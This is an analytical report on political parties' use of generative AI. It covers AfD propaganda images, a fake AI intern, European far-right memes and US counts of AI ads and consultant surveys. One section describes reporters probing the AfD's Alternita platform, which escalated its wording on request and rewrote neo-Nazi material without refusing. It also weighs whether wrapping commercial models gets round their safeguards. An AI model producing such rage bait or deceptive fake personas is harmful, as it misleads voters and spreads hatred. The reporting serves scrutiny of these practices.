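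Three publications close to the AfD, Junge Freiheit, Compact and Deutschland Kurier, illustrated stories about migration and crime with AI images. Deutschland Kurier published one with the slogan "Heimreise statt Einreise" ("travel home instead of immigration"), which the neo-Nazi NPD had used in the 2010s. The analysts found that one upload of the image got 88 shares on Facebook, and a re-upload by another account, with 81,000 followers, got 279. A party's sympathisers can spread material this way without anyone coordinating them.

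Compact announced an AI-generated woman, Larissa Wagner, as its new intern. Her profile describes her as a 22-year-old Christian from Senftenberg in Brandenburg, and Compact published AI videos of her conducting interviews. She was one of three AI-generated "influencers" in the sample, all young women who matched the far-right ideal of how a German woman should look. The analysts suggest she was meant to make followers feel that they knew her personally.

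The three accounts were mostly unsuccessful. Their posts rarely drew more than ten comments, many of which pointed out that the woman was artificial or made fun of her, although a few users replied that the message was what mattered. The AI-generated songs had mixed results. The sample included 102 music videos, one of which warned German women that a relationship with a Muslim man would end in their deaths. The most hateful of these videos typically got between 10 and 500 likes and shares. Six TikTok videos got more than 10,000 likes each, and all six urged viewers to support the AfD to "save Germany".

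Flops like Larissa Wagner help show why AI is attractive. A party or magazine that had hired an actress and a film crew would have been embarrassed to get only ten comments. With AI, it can try a fake intern, dozens of songs and a train full of patriots, and keep whatever people share. A left-wing party could do the same. Anyone who later collected only the successes would overestimate how well AI persuades people.

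### Alternita

By the summer of 2026, the AfD had gone from making single pictures with other companies' image generators to having its own content platform, Alternita. *Die Propaganda-KI der AfD*, by the German investigative newsroom Correctiv, revealed that a company belonging to the party's federal executive had built it. Correctiv got access before the party presented the tool at its conference in Erfurt. Its reporters did this by posing as AfD members, according to Ellerton's *Investigation* (2026).

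Alternita works roughly as follows:

1. A party member types in a message or uploads a source, such as a newspaper article about migration.
2. A commercial AI model turns it into a social media post or press release in the party's style.
3. The platform adds an AI-generated graphic in the party's design.
4. The member can ask for stronger wording, and gets it.
5. The member publishes the result, generally without a label saying that AI was involved.

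The platform was advertised as producing finished posts within five minutes, with the user's own positions and branding. It was meant to save members time and make them sound alike online. It was past the prototype stage, since the channels of the party's co-leader, Alice Weidel, were already connected to it.

Alternita is a layer of software on top of models from three American companies: OpenAI's GPT models, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. The AfD did not train a model for any of this. Companies of all kinds build products this way. Such software sends the model a request over the internet, usually with standing instructions about tone and format, and shows the user the response. Members can use Alternita without opening ChatGPT or knowing how to write a good prompt.

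The reporters tested Alternita's limits. It wrote a post warning of a "rainbow dictatorship" and automatically attached a picture of a burning rainbow flag. When they uploaded articles on migration and asked for more provocative versions, the wording escalated to a demand for "immediate and comprehensive remigration" and a "citizenship moratorium". They also uploaded material from a neo-Nazi publication, and Alternita turned it into new posts without an error message or a refusal. The Irish Times' *AI software that generates ‘rage bait’ developed by Germany’s far-right AfD* (2026) calls this kind of output "rage bait", meaning content intended to make people angry enough to comment and share.

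The reporters' investigation is very strong evidence that a far-right party, the AfD, uses AI in an organised way with its leadership's knowledge. It is weaker evidence about what the party publishes, because the reporters chose the inputs, including the neo-Nazi one, to test what the tool would accept. Ordinary members may mostly give it press releases on topics such as energy prices. Finding out would require the platform's logs or a comparison of its output with posts on members' accounts.

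Ellerton also concludes that building commercial models into a platform like Alternita gets round the safeguards of the companies that make them. The reporters' results are consistent with that but don't prove it, which would require giving the same articles and requests to ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude directly. Alternita bypassed a safeguard only if the ordinary chatbots would have refused. They might also have written the posts, perhaps because the companies allow users to write in favour of harsh but legal policies. "Remigration" was already a regular theme of AfD posts in 2024, and a model that refused to express a legal party's demands would draw different complaints. The burning flag and the neo-Nazi source are more likely examples of a failed safeguard.

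Markus Beckedahl, who runs the Center for Digital Rights and Democracy, told Correctiv that the AfD was in a "legal gray area" and warned that Alternita could become the command centre of a "bot army" that posted far-right content every second. That would be an influence operation if the accounts pretended to be independent citizens. But Beckedahl was describing what the platform might become, and a tool that helps real members write posts for their own accounts isn't a bot army, whatever the posts say.

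Ellerton leaves open whether OpenAI, Google and Anthropic will enforce their rules against the AfD, as they have against users in other countries. The three US companies have considerable leverage, because the nationalist party's leader depends partly on them for social media and any of them could close the party's account. The AfD could then switch to a model with publicly available weights and run it on its own computers, but that would take more work than renting one.

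Apart from its content, Alternita is a case of ordinary adoption. Parties have many candidates and volunteers who are short of time and write badly, and head offices have always wanted them to stick to the agreed message. A Green district councillor would find it just as convenient to produce posts in five minutes. Most of what Alternita does is office work, where the argument about scruples predicts little difference between parties. It differs from routine campaign software in the party's message and, possibly, the party's indifference to labels.

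### Other parties in Europe

Similar images turn up in at least five other countries. *How the European far-right is using AI-generated content to engage voters* is a spring 2025 investigation from the European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), a network of fact-checkers and researchers. Fact-checkers in Italy, Spain, France, Poland and Ireland worked with the research group AI Forensics to compile examples and interview academics about them.

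The most common example is a depiction of a ruined future. In July 2023 the Polish politician Dariusz Matecki posted a video of what would supposedly happen if the centrist Donald Tusk came to power, with AI-generated migrants breaking into the country and caricatured transgender teachers in its schools. The French politician Éric Zemmour depicted Emmanuel Macron's presidency in a similar way in 2024. In April 2025 Silvia Sardone, of Italy's Lega, shared a video of "Milan in 2050", in which churches had become mosques and Islamic flags covered the monuments. A newspaper cartoonist could have drawn all of these scenes. They are not deepfakes, and because they are set in an imagined future, viewers should not mistake them for news.

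Some were not the parties' own ideas. Sardone said in her caption that she was reposting a video from the internet. It belonged to a TikTok trend that began with imagining European capitals in the future and later turned racist. In March 2025 Vox, the Spanish far-right party, joined two crazes, one for redrawing pictures in the style of Studio Ghibli and the other for turning people into packaged dolls. Vox used the dolls to mock the centre-right People's Party and the Socialists for voting together in the European Parliament. Millions of people with no interest in politics were making the same kinds of pictures at the time. Daniele Battista, a sociologist at the University of Salerno, argues that the far right relies on such pop material because voters have lost interest in politics, and because a meme can pass for a harmless joke while carrying a radical message. This fairly describes how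 Vox used the trend, but the same approach would also suit a liberal party whose voters have lost interest in politics.

Italy's Lega party published headlines about real news stories involving migrants or Muslims, such as one about an Iranian who abused his wife and beat his son, with AI-generated pictures of the people involved. It often pixelated the faces, as newspapers do to protect someone's identity. The faces were invented and needed no protection, but pixelating them made the pictures look like real photographs. In April 2025, opposition parties complained to Agcom, the communications regulator, that the images were deceptive and designed to spread hatred. The Lega answered that all its images were based on facts.

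On that view, a picture illustrates a true story, so it doesn't matter whether the man in it exists. Jonathan Leader Maynard, who teaches international politics at King's College London, told the investigators that people who spread such claims probably don't think of them as misinformation. His explanation differs slightly from the one about scruples, in which a politician knows that an image will mislead people and posts it anyway. Maynard's politician believes that the image is true in the only sense that matters. The pixelated faces are hard to reconcile with this more charitable account, because someone who thought of the picture as a mere illustration would have had no reason to disguise it as a news photograph.

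EDMO concludes that far-right parties across Europe increasingly rely on generative AI. Its examples show that the practice has spread to many countries, but it gives no counts, and all the examples are from the far right because that was the subject of the investigation. Image generators also improved greatly between 2023 and 2025, so the same fact-checkers would probably have found more AI images in any party's posts at the end of the period than at the beginning.

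### Extremists, anonymous pages and money

Groups outside the parties have fewer lawyers and less reputation to protect, so they could be expected to use AI more freely. The Violence Prevention Network, a German organisation that works on deradicalisation, monitors several kinds of extremists, including the far right. Its report *The Use of AI by Extremist Actors on Social Media* (2026) finds that extremists of various ideologies use images that appear to be AI-generated. The monitoring team describes the images as presumed AI, which is sensible because a good fake may contain no visible flaw. The finding is evidence against the claim that only the far right uses AI images, but it does not show whether the far right uses them more than other extremists do.

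Anonymous pages present another difficulty, because their operators may not believe what they post. In July 2026, six weeks before a state election in Saxony-Anhalt, Mimikama's *Vier Facebook-Seiten verwalten 21 Gruppen mit AfD-Bezug* (2026) described four Facebook pages that ran 21 German political groups but had no profile pictures or content of their own. Mimikama, an Austrian fact-checking organisation, found that cover accounts and AI-generated posts kept the groups active, and that the groups friendly to the AfD were growing especially fast. The 21 groups had 662,196 memberships in total. The number of people must be smaller, since a keen supporter may well join several groups.

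Whoever ran those pages was plainly hiding their identity, which several kinds of people might want to do. A party, its allies or a foreign government could have been building an audience before the election. Or the owner could have wanted to make money, having noticed that angry posts about migrants bring in more members than angry posts about pensions.

The money motive is plausible because platforms' payment schemes favour "content farms", which produce large amounts of emotional and very similar material, according to apabiz (2026), an anti-fascist archive in Berlin. Such farms recently produced a series of AI-generated pictures of concentration camps that falsified history to attract clicks, though the pictures looked as if they came from someone with a strong interest in the Holocaust. The same operator could publish far-right videos and pictures of injured puppies on the same day.

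It is therefore risky to infer a political movement's habits from unsigned far-right content. To separate believers from people who post for money, an investigator can check what else the operator publishes, whether the account takes part in a payment scheme, and whether it changes sides when another subject becomes popular. The categories overlap, since a believer may also welcome the income, and a video of migrants attacking a woman does the same harm whatever the motive. But the difference matters for the claim about movements, because a content farm that found a market among AfD supporters is evidence of demand for such videos and provides very little evidence about whether the far right makes more of them.

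### The centre and the left

Investigators have also found AI use outside the far right. Britain's Labour Party made the video of talking animals that it later withdrew. DGAP, the German Council on Foreign Relations, studied several parties in Germany's 2024 elections and found that the AfD led in the strategic use of AI-generated content, while smaller parties used AI to make up for a lack of resources. It also judged that the parties used AI mainly to reinforce their existing narratives and less for direct attacks.

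The closest parallel to the far right's images of criminals comes from Andrew Cuomo, a lifelong centrist. In October 2025 his campaign for mayor of New York posted, and soon deleted, an AI-generated advertisement in which invented criminals declared their support for his left-wing opponent, Zohran Mamdani. Much like an AfD post, it used generated images of frightening people to play on a fear about crime and linked them to a rival. Cuomo wasn't calling for anyone's deportation, and this is a single case, but the advertisement would have fitted into the German collection if the AfD had posted it.

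Donald Trump's AI posts are better known than any of these, and they also raise the question of what happens when a head of government publishes such material. Leaving Trump aside, a journalist could write an investigation called "How the political centre uses AI", with Labour's AI-generated animals, Cuomo's AI-generated criminals and a few more examples from each European country. It would give readers the impression that centrists were especially drawn to AI.

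### Why one-sided samples cannot settle the comparison

In the AfD investigation, for example, Hiller and Maristany de las Casas wanted a balanced collection, so they gathered around 200 posts from each platform except YouTube, where they found 85. The total of 883 therefore largely reflects their own target. If a second team had applied the same method to the German Greens and their supporters, and the Greens had used AI in only one post out of fifty, the team would have needed to search longer and include more supporters' accounts. But it could still have collected about 200 posts per platform and written a report of the same length.

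The collection would look much the same whether the AfD used AI ten times as often as the Greens or equally often, so it can't show which is true. The researchers state that their sample doesn't represent which actors post the most AI content, and that they chose the AfD because earlier research had already identified it as a prolific user. That choice was reasonable for studying the party's methods, and it becomes a problem only when others cite the 883 posts as proof that the far right uses AI more.

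The same limit applies to the claim that the far right uses AI differently. Pictures of menacing migrants are common in the AfD's AI content and probably rare in the Greens', but that difference existed before AI. If migration were the subject of two thirds of the AfD's AI pictures and two thirds of its ordinary ones, AI would have changed who made the pictures and what they cost without changing the message.

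Some of the investigators' findings are harder to explain as ordinary adoption. The Lega's pixelated faces and Compact's nonexistent intern were both attempts to make invented people pass for real ones, which a wish to save money doesn't explain. Whether other parties do this less often still has to be measured. The AfD's 23% on X could be part of that comparison if someone applied the same detection method to posts by the Christian Democrats, the Social Democrats, the Greens and the Left over the same six months.

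## Counts of AI-generated content across parties

In the United States, two groups of researchers have each applied one method to both main parties, with very different results. Gueorguieva and colleagues ran AI-detection software on material from thousands of candidates and found about 5% more AI in Republicans' content than in Democrats'. The Wesleyan Media Project, a team of political scientists who track election advertising, keeps a list of advertisements made with AI. *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that by mid-October 2026, Republican sponsors had paid for 81% of the advertisements on the list and Democrats for 12%. The two teams studied different material from different years, which probably explains most of the disagreement.

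### Websites, posts and emails

Gueorguieva and colleagues looked for the top two candidates in general elections from 2023 to 2025, for offices from mayor to US senator. They identified 12,977 people but could calculate an AI score for only 7,144, because they found no usable content for the rest. They had website text from 6,511 candidates, images posted on X from 1,906, written posts on X from 696 and emails from 289. Most candidates were running for state legislatures, so the study describes ordinary American politicians much better than famous ones.

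The researchers used Pangram, a commercial detector, to find AI-written text. It labels each sample as human, AI or mixed, and scores it from 0 (no AI assistance) to 1 (entirely AI-generated). The researchers counted mixed samples as AI. Pangram works best on passages of more than 100 words in complete sentences, so it suits websites and emails better than posts on X. It flagged 7.6% of about 30,000 samples. The rate was 8.2% for posts, 7.5% for website text and 3.7% for emails. False alarms probably didn't inflate these figures much, since they were rare in the independent evaluations that the researchers cite. If Pangram mistook one human-written sample in a hundred for AI, the errors would account for fewer than 300 of the roughly 2,300 samples it flagged.

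The image figures are much less reliable. The researchers used GPT-5.4-mini, a general-purpose OpenAI model, after testing it on 340 images from an earlier study, half of them labelled as AI-generated. The model agreed with the labels on 78.3% of the images. It missed about a third of the AI images (16.5% of all 340) and wrongly flagged about a tenth of the others (5.2% of all 340).

The model flagged only 6.1% of the candidates' 104,562 images, or about 6,400. If it had raised false alarms as often as in the test, it would have flagged more than 10,000 ordinary images, so its false alarms must have been rarer on campaign images, though it isn't clear how much rarer. If there were none and the model still missed a third of the AI images, the true share would be about 9%. If most of the flagged images were false alarms, the true share could be far below 6.1%. The researchers call their estimates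 a lower bound on real use, which is reasonable for text but doesn't follow for images.

The test images came from *Synthetic Politics* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2025), a study of ordinary users' posts on X about the 2024 presidential election. According to Gueorguieva and colleagues, it found that roughly 12% of the images in those posts were AI-generated. That is about twice the rate for candidates, but the comparison is rough because the two studies used different detectors.

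### The magnitude score

The researchers combined text and images into one number for each candidate, which they call magnitude. They calculated it in three steps:

1. They averaged the AI scores of the candidate's text samples, giving longer samples more weight.
2. They worked out what share of the candidate's images the model had flagged.
3. They averaged those two results, weighted by how many text samples and images the candidate had.

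Suppose a candidate has two text samples, one of 600 tokens with a score of 0 and one of 400 tokens with a score of 0.5. (A token is a word or part of a word.) The text result is the average score weighted by token count, which is 0.2. The candidate also has eight images, one of them flagged, so the image result is 0.125. Two of the ten items are text and eight are images, so the magnitude is 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125, or 0.14. That would be high, since the average for every type of office in 2024 was between 0.05 and 0.07.

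This formula gives one image the same weight as a whole web page. The researchers collected about 55 images for each candidate whose X images they had, so an active poster's score depends mainly on the image detector, which is the less reliable of the two. The score also can't show how many candidates use AI. About 97% of the candidates with usable content scored above zero, but Pangram almost never gives text a score of exactly zero, so even a candidate who wrote every word personally could score above zero.

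Average scores rose over the period, from 0.024 in 2023 to 0.055 in 2024 and 0.089 in 2025 for state senate candidates. The US House average in 2025 was higher, at 0.135, but only 12 candidates ran that year, all in special elections.

### Party, incumbency and money

Republicans' average magnitude, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.003 higher than Democrats' after the researchers controlled for incumbency, funding, type of office and state law. This is a relative difference of about 5%, equivalent to about three more AI-generated items in every thousand. The 95% confidence interval runs from almost zero to 0.006, so the study gives fairly good evidence that a difference exists and that it is small.

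The same average gap could also come from a large difference among a few candidates. If 3% of Republicans scored 0.1 higher than their Democratic counterparts and the other 97% scored the same as theirs, the overall gap would still be 0.003. A small faction of very enthusiastic AI users would therefore produce the same gap as a slight preference for AI among all Republicans. Comparing the highest scorers in each party could distinguish the two explanations.

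Incumbency made a much bigger difference. Incumbents scored about 20% lower than challengers, and candidates for open seats about 7% lower. This supports part of the outsider explanation, in which people without an established position gain the most from AI. But incumbents may also just have older websites, with text that predates ChatGPT.

Campaigns with more money scored slightly higher. Other things being equal, a campaign with about $238,000 would score nearly 4% higher than one with about $20,000. The effect is tiny, but it counts against the idea that poor campaigns turn to AI because they can't pay for anything else. The researchers also found no sign that money affected challengers and incumbents differently, and concluded that something besides funding probably explains the incumbency gap.

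### Wesleyan's list of advertisements

The second measurement, by the Wesleyan Media Project (2026), covers paid advertising, including video, which Gueorguieva and colleagues did not analyse. The project published its first tally in May 2026 and has updated it several times.

| Tally | Advertisements | Spending | Republican sponsors | Democratic sponsors | With an AI label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
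| May 2026 | 33 | $19.7 million | 70% | 18% | 48% |
| September 2026 | 164 | Just under $80 million | 80% | 11% | 31% |
| October 2026 | 220 | $137 million | 81% | 12% | 27% |
| After the election | Not given | $187 million | 90% | Not given | Not given |

The party percentages are shares of the advertisements. Republican and Democratic sponsors include each party's candidates and the outside groups that support it. The remaining sponsors are independents and groups campaigning on an issue. According to Greenwood, the project found less than $50,000 of spending on AI advertisements in the 2024 elections.

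The post-election figures come from Deck (2026), *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, a short item crediting Loreben Tuquero of Poynter, a journalism institute. Deck puts the total at more than 3,000 times the amount spent in 2024, which fits Wesleyan's figure for that year and suggests that the total continues the same series. The 90% Republican share is harder to reconcile with the earlier counts. Starting from October's 220 advertisements, reaching 90% would have taken at least 200 more, even if all of them were Republican. The list had grown by only 56 in the six weeks before that count. The 90% may exclude sponsors who belonged to neither party. On that basis, the Republican share was already 87% in October, so the last row is weak evidence of a late Republican surge.

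### How an advertisement gets onto the list

The project identifies AI advertisements through labels, press reports, its own staff's suspicions and AdImpact, a company that tracks political advertising. In May, staff had only just begun checking advertisements themselves and were behind on recent ones, so some of the increase from 33 advertisements to 164 may reflect a more thorough search. Much of the increase must be real, though, since 20 of the first 33 had appeared since the start of April.

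Michael Franz, one of the project's directors, said in May that it could catch obvious deepfakes but missed subtler uses of AI. His example of an obvious deepfake was an advertisement in the Maine governor's race that showed a Republican candidate holding a pile of cash while Barack Obama patted him on the back.

Viewers can identify some AI-generated advertisements by their visual errors. The Texas Tribune (2026) examined one from the Texas primaries that showed the Republican Wesley Hunt in a polling place. Signs in the background were blurred, an American flag had an odd fold, and Hunt's movements looked slightly unnatural. Such errors should become rarer as video generators improve, so a list that depends partly on people noticing them will miss more AI-generated advertisements.

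Ken Paxton's deepfake of James Talarico rewriting the Book of Genesis, which Dale Leal described, is the sort of advertisement the project is likely to catch because it has a label, a famous target, an absurd scene and press coverage. An earlier Paxton advertisement quoted Talarico as saying that the border should have "a giant welcome mat" but left out the rest of his remarks, according to the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact. Cutting a quotation short can mislead viewers at least as much as a cartoonish deepfake, but the list doesn't include it because it doesn't require AI.

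Republican AI advertisements also tend to be more noticeable. Political Wire's *$137 Million in AI-Generated Ads Flood the Midterms* (2026) quotes a New York Times report that Republicans have used AI to show their opponents alongside polarising Democrats such as Hillary Clinton and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. If Democrats mostly used AI for backgrounds and voice-overs, the list would exaggerate the difference between the parties.

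This bias would have to be very large to explain the whole gap, though. October's percentages work out to about 178 Republican advertisements and 26 Democratic ones. If the researchers had found half of all Republican AI advertisements, the real number would be 356. If Democrats had made just as many, the researchers would have found only 7% of theirs. That could happen if Democrats used AI in ways that left almost no visible trace, but the parties would then still differ greatly in how they used it. The list also fits Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026), which reported in April that Democrats had, with few exceptions, not been using AI in advertisements and that their staff worried about privacy and their own jobs.

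### AI advertisements compared with all advertisements

Republicans might have more AI advertisements only because they run more advertisements overall, like the party in the earlier example that published 200 images while its rival published 100. Spending figures make it possible to check this.

In September, according to the Wesleyan Media Project, pro-Republican sponsors accounted for 83% of the almost $80 million spent on the listed advertisements, and pro-Democratic sponsors for 14%. That is about $66 million against $11 million, or six to one.

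Republicans also spent more on advertising overall, but by a much smaller margin. Wesleyan Media Project's *GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows* (2026) reports $267 million for Republican Senate candidates and $196 million for Democratic ones between September 28 and October 11, or about 1.4 to one. In the seven closest Senate races, Republicans spent $947 million and Democrats $625 million, or 1.5 to one, according to AdImpact figures in Political Wire's *GOP Ad Blitz Targets Senate, Not House* (2026). Spending in the closest House races was nearly even.

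The size of the parties' budgets explains only a small part of the gap. For each dollar they spent on advertising, Republicans put about four times as much as Democrats (six divided by 1.5) into AI advertisements that the project could identify. Using the nearly even House figures would give about six times as much. Even in the Texas Senate race, where Republicans had 73% of the spending in early October, their spending advantage was less than three to one.

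This calculation is rough because the AI figures cover all kinds of races up to September, while the comparison figures come from close or expensive congressional races in the autumn. Dollars are also an imperfect measure of what voters see. Outside groups pay more for airtime than candidates do, and Republicans relied on them more, so in the same two weeks the Republican lead in Senate spots on broadcast television was only 146,000 to 122,000. Even allowing for these problems, the six-to-one ratio would still be far from an even split.

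AI advertisements still made up a very small share of campaign ad spending. The $137 million the project had found by mid-October was about 2% of the $7 billion spent on all advertising by the end of the month, a total from the Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races* (2026). The post-election figure of $187 million is about 1.6% of the $11.6 billion that AdImpact had projected for the whole cycle, according to TV Technology's *Study*.

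The same numbers give a rough rate for each party. If each party had spent half of the $7 billion, and their shares of AI spending were the same in October as in September, Republicans would have spent about 3% of their advertising money on AI advertisements and Democrats about 0.5%. The Republican rate would be six times the Democratic rate, but about 97% of Republican spending would still have gone to advertisements with no known AI. Undetected uses of AI would raise both parties' rates.

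### Why the two results differ

The most important difference is probably timing. Gueorguieva and colleagues' data end in 2025, while almost all the spending on Wesleyan's list came in 2026. A candidate who never used AI video in 2024 could have broadcast three deepfakes by October 2026. Some of the Republican lead in advertising may have emerged after Gueorguieva and colleagues collected their data.

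The two teams also studied different people. Gueorguieva and colleagues gave a state legislator with a single web page the same weight as a US senator, whereas a few rich sponsors can dominate a list of advertisements. Many of those sponsors are not candidates. In early October, outside groups accounted for 82% of spending in the Ohio Senate race, according to the Wesleyan Media Project. An outside group that produced only deepfakes would not affect any candidate's magnitude score.

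Finally, the material differs in how much it matters to be seen using AI. A candidate who asks a chatbot to tidy up a page about roads probably hopes nobody will notice, while someone who puts an opponent next to Hillary Clinton in an AI-generated scene wants as many people as possible to see it, whatever they think of how it was made. The two results would be consistent if Republicans and Democrats were about equally willing to use AI for routine writing, but Republicans were much more willing to use it for attack videos.

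That pattern roughly fits the argument about scruples, under which parties should differ over provocative fakes but hardly at all over office work. It also fits a simpler explanation, that Republican consultants tried AI video early, liked the results and told their colleagues. Running the same detectors on the parties' 2026 websites would help, because if Republicans had also pulled well ahead in ordinary text, the difference would not be specific to attack videos.

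### Labels and state laws

Hardly anyone in either party labels AI content. Gueorguieva and colleagues searched all their collected campaign website text and found only one disclosure that a site contained material created with AI. They also manually checked 505 randomly chosen X posts with images that their model had flagged as AI-generated. None had a label from the candidate or the platform. Some of those images were surely false positives, which need no label. But if even a fifth were AI-generated, about 100 posts lacked a label they should have had.

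The AfD labelled fewer than 2% of its AI posts, but ordinary American candidates did no better, so a lack of labels is poor evidence of a specifically far-right attitude to honesty.

Advertisements are labelled more often, at 27% in Wesleyan's October tally. The true share is probably lower, because the project finds some advertisements through their labels and is therefore more likely to miss unlabelled ones. This may also partly explain why the labelled share fell from 48% in May, when staff had barely begun to look for unlabelled advertisements themselves. The published figures don't break labels down by party, so they can't show whether Republicans are less open about using AI.

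Political advertisers can often legally leave AI-generated content unlabelled. No federal law requires a label, though the Democratic congresswoman Shontel Brown proposed one that would in October 2026. Franz and Ridout (2026), in *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, blame a patchwork of state laws for the many unlabelled advertisements. Between 2019 and 2025, 24 states passed laws requiring labels on some AI content in elections, and Texas and Minnesota prohibited some of it. Most of these laws apply only to "materially deceptive" content, and many apply only in the weeks or months before an election.

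The penalties vary widely. Someone who breaks the Texas law can go to prison for a year, while Colorado's penalty is at least 10% of what the sponsor paid to promote the deepfake. Hardly anyone has tested these laws in court, so it is unclear which uses they cover, but campaigns have started to use them against each other. Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026) reports that Democrats in New York asked election officials to investigate an AI advertisement from a Republican campaign for governor, alleging that it lacked a required notice. Many states are more lenient about obvious satire, which might include the cartoonish advertisements for Spencer Pratt, a candidate for mayor of Los Angeles.

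Gueorguieva and colleagues got mixed results when they tested whether the laws reduce AI use. In a simple comparison, candidates in states with a law used slightly more AI than candidates in other states, by about 6% where the law required labels and 15% where it prohibited deceptive content. States where AI was already common may have been quicker to pass laws, which would produce this result even if the laws reduced AI use.

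The researchers therefore also compared candidates in the same state before and after its law took effect, allowing for nationwide changes from year to year. They found no clear difference for candidates overall, or for state or municipal candidates. Only candidates for Congress showed a clear difference, using modestly less AI under a law, and the researchers warn that this doesn't prove the laws caused the drop. The laws target deception, but the study measured all AI content, including harmless text, so a law could have stopped deceptive deepfakes without changing these scores.

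### What a Republican lead says about the far right

Wesleyan's tallies are good evidence that Republican sponsors used conspicuous AI in advertising far more than Democratic sponsors did in 2026. They refute the strongest version of the ordinary-adoption view, that every party takes up a new tool at the same speed. They are much weaker evidence about the far right, because the project sorts sponsors only by party.

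Republicans also make AI advertisements about each other. In the primary for Kentucky's fourth congressional district, deepfakes attacked both the incumbent, Thomas Massie, and his Trump-endorsed challenger, Ed Gallrein, according to a Louisville Public Media report that PolitiFact cites. If the Republicans using AI were mainly those in Trump's movement, most of the deepfakes should have come from Gallrein's side. One primary can't settle this, but researchers could classify the roughly 178 Republican advertisements by sponsor, using candidates' positions on immigration and on the limits of presidential power. They would also need to count the advertisements each group made without AI.

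The subjects of the known advertisements don't show whether the advertisements are far-right either. Republicans have long linked opponents to Hillary Clinton or Barack Obama, and for years editors did this with photographs. The Talarico deepfake is about religion, and the Maine advertisement suggests that a Republican is too friendly with Democrats. Some of the other 200 or so advertisements may well be nativist. If so, a count of those would be better evidence about the far right than a count by party.

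The Republican lead is more surprising because Republicans were defending majorities in both houses of Congress in 2026, and incumbents used less AI than challengers in Gueorguieva and colleagues' data. If the same were true of advertisements, the Democrats should have been ahead, so something about the Republican Party, its consultants or its donors must have outweighed the effect of incumbency. Ideology is only one possible explanation. The White House's enthusiasm for AI and the Democrats' wariness of it could have produced the same gap even if the parties had identical views on immigration.

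A count in a country with many parties is a better test, because voters and researchers can tell a far-right party from a conservative one. Kruschinski and Votta found that the AfD led Germany's other major parties, including the conservative Christian Democrats, which is more direct evidence about the far right than anything in the American figures. But the AfD's lead may partly reflect its position as an outsider, since American challengers also used more AI than incumbents, and a shortage of money did not explain the difference.

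## Surveys and interviews with campaigners and the public

Researchers can count only what campaigns publish, and campaigns do much of their AI work in private. In March 2026 the American Association of Political Consultants (AAPC), a trade body with members in both parties, asked 213 consultants how AI had been most valuable in their work. The most common answer was drafting proposals and other internal documents (38%), followed by summarising research, news or transcripts (37%). Only 16% chose making videos, graphics and similar material, according to AAPC's *Artificial Intelligence in Political Consulting* (2026).

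### Simulated voters and texting bots

In April 2026, Republican strategists told Axios about several tools whose output voters never see. Aaru uses AI agents to simulate voters in a particular area. A campaign can poll these agents about a candidate or use them to predict how real voters will respond to an advertisement. MiroFish also simulates people, but to forecast how events will change their behaviour. A campaign enters polling data and news stories and asks, for example, what would happen if the Iran war ended. EyesOver scans social media for sudden shifts in public opinion.

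The evidence that these tools work comes from their customers. One strategist called EyesOver "crazy accurate", and others said Aaru was much faster and cheaper than a traditional poll. A cheap poll of simulated people is useful only if real people would have given similar answers, which strategists can check by also running a traditional poll. The tools have no particularly right-wing features.

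A Republican operative also expected AI agents to start phoning voters to persuade them. NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) describes bots that were already doing this by text message by July. A person usually writes and sends the first message. If the voter replies, the bot takes over, answers questions in the candidate's style and records what the voter cares about, which the campaign can use in later messages. One company, Vector Political, had sent 2.5 million texts that year and held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations.

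Democrats use such tools too, sometimes reluctantly. Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate for Congress in West Virginia, told CBS News in *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) that he was "personally pretty against AI", but his campaign used chatbots to text voters. Higher Ground Labs' *A debrief from Higher Ground’s California Primary AI Debrief, June 24, 2026* (2026) describes a congressional campaign whose two engineers built their own software for canvassing and phone calls. They connected its database to Anthropic's Claude so staff could ask questions in plain English. The campaign made 1.5 million calls at about a quarter of the usual cost per call.

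After the midterms, it emerged that a staffer for Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House, had built a program called Caucus Pulse, largely with Claude. *Democrats' AI Dilemma* (Mesa, 2026) reports that the program went through 114,647 social media posts, mostly by House members and journalists. It tracked factions among House Democrats, recorded which of them defended Jeffries against racist attacks, and wrote one-liners for him to use against Republicans. Jeffries's office called it a staffer's personal experiment and said he had never used its material. Aides have long collected press clippings for party leaders, who want to know who is loyal, but with AI one aide could monitor hundreds of accounts.

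### Consultants in the two parties

In the AAPC survey, which had about 96 respondents from each party, Republican consultants used AI more often than Democratic ones and were much more optimistic about it.

| Answer | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Use AI for work at least once a day | 49% | 64% |
| Find AI very effective in their work | 31% | 40% |
| Expect AI's future impact on campaigns to be positive | 27% | 59% |
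| Want more regulation of AI in campaigns | 82% | 53% |
| Think it unethical to recreate a candidate's printed quote as audio without disclosing it | 81% | 68% |
| Think it unethical to invent voter testimonials with AI without disclosing it | 94% | 86% |

The 15-point gap in daily use in one survey is weak evidence on its own, because a difference of up to about 14 points could arise by chance with groups this small. But AAPC Foundation's *2024 AI Member Survey Executive Summary* (2025) reports almost the same gap a year earlier, when 28% of Democrats and 44% of Republicans used AI daily. That survey had 200 respondents, was accompanied by 15 in-depth interviews, and was sponsored by Microsoft, which sells AI tools. Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers* (2026) reports that Republicans were also more likely to use AI daily in a separate survey of 2,060 federal policymakers and senior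 staff, at about 1.2 times the rate of Democrats.

By 2026 Democratic consultants had passed the level of AI adoption that Republicans had reached in 2025. They appear to be taking up the same tool about a year later, as would happen in ordinary adoption if one side started earlier. Higher Ground Labs puts the Republican lead at roughly 20 points, citing data from an AAPC committee, but it invests in campaign technology for Democrats and has an interest in persuading them that they are behind. Its own regular survey, described in *Takeaways from our 2024 Election Tech Survey*, covers only progressive campaigns, so it can't compare the parties.

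Consultants' daily use of AI differs much less between the parties than spending on AI advertisements does. About 1.3 Republican consultants use AI daily for every Democratic consultant who does, but Republican sponsors outspent Democratic ones by six to one on known AI advertisements. General enthusiasm for AI therefore explains only a small part of the Republican lead in advertising, and the rest must come from differences in what the parties are willing to show voters.

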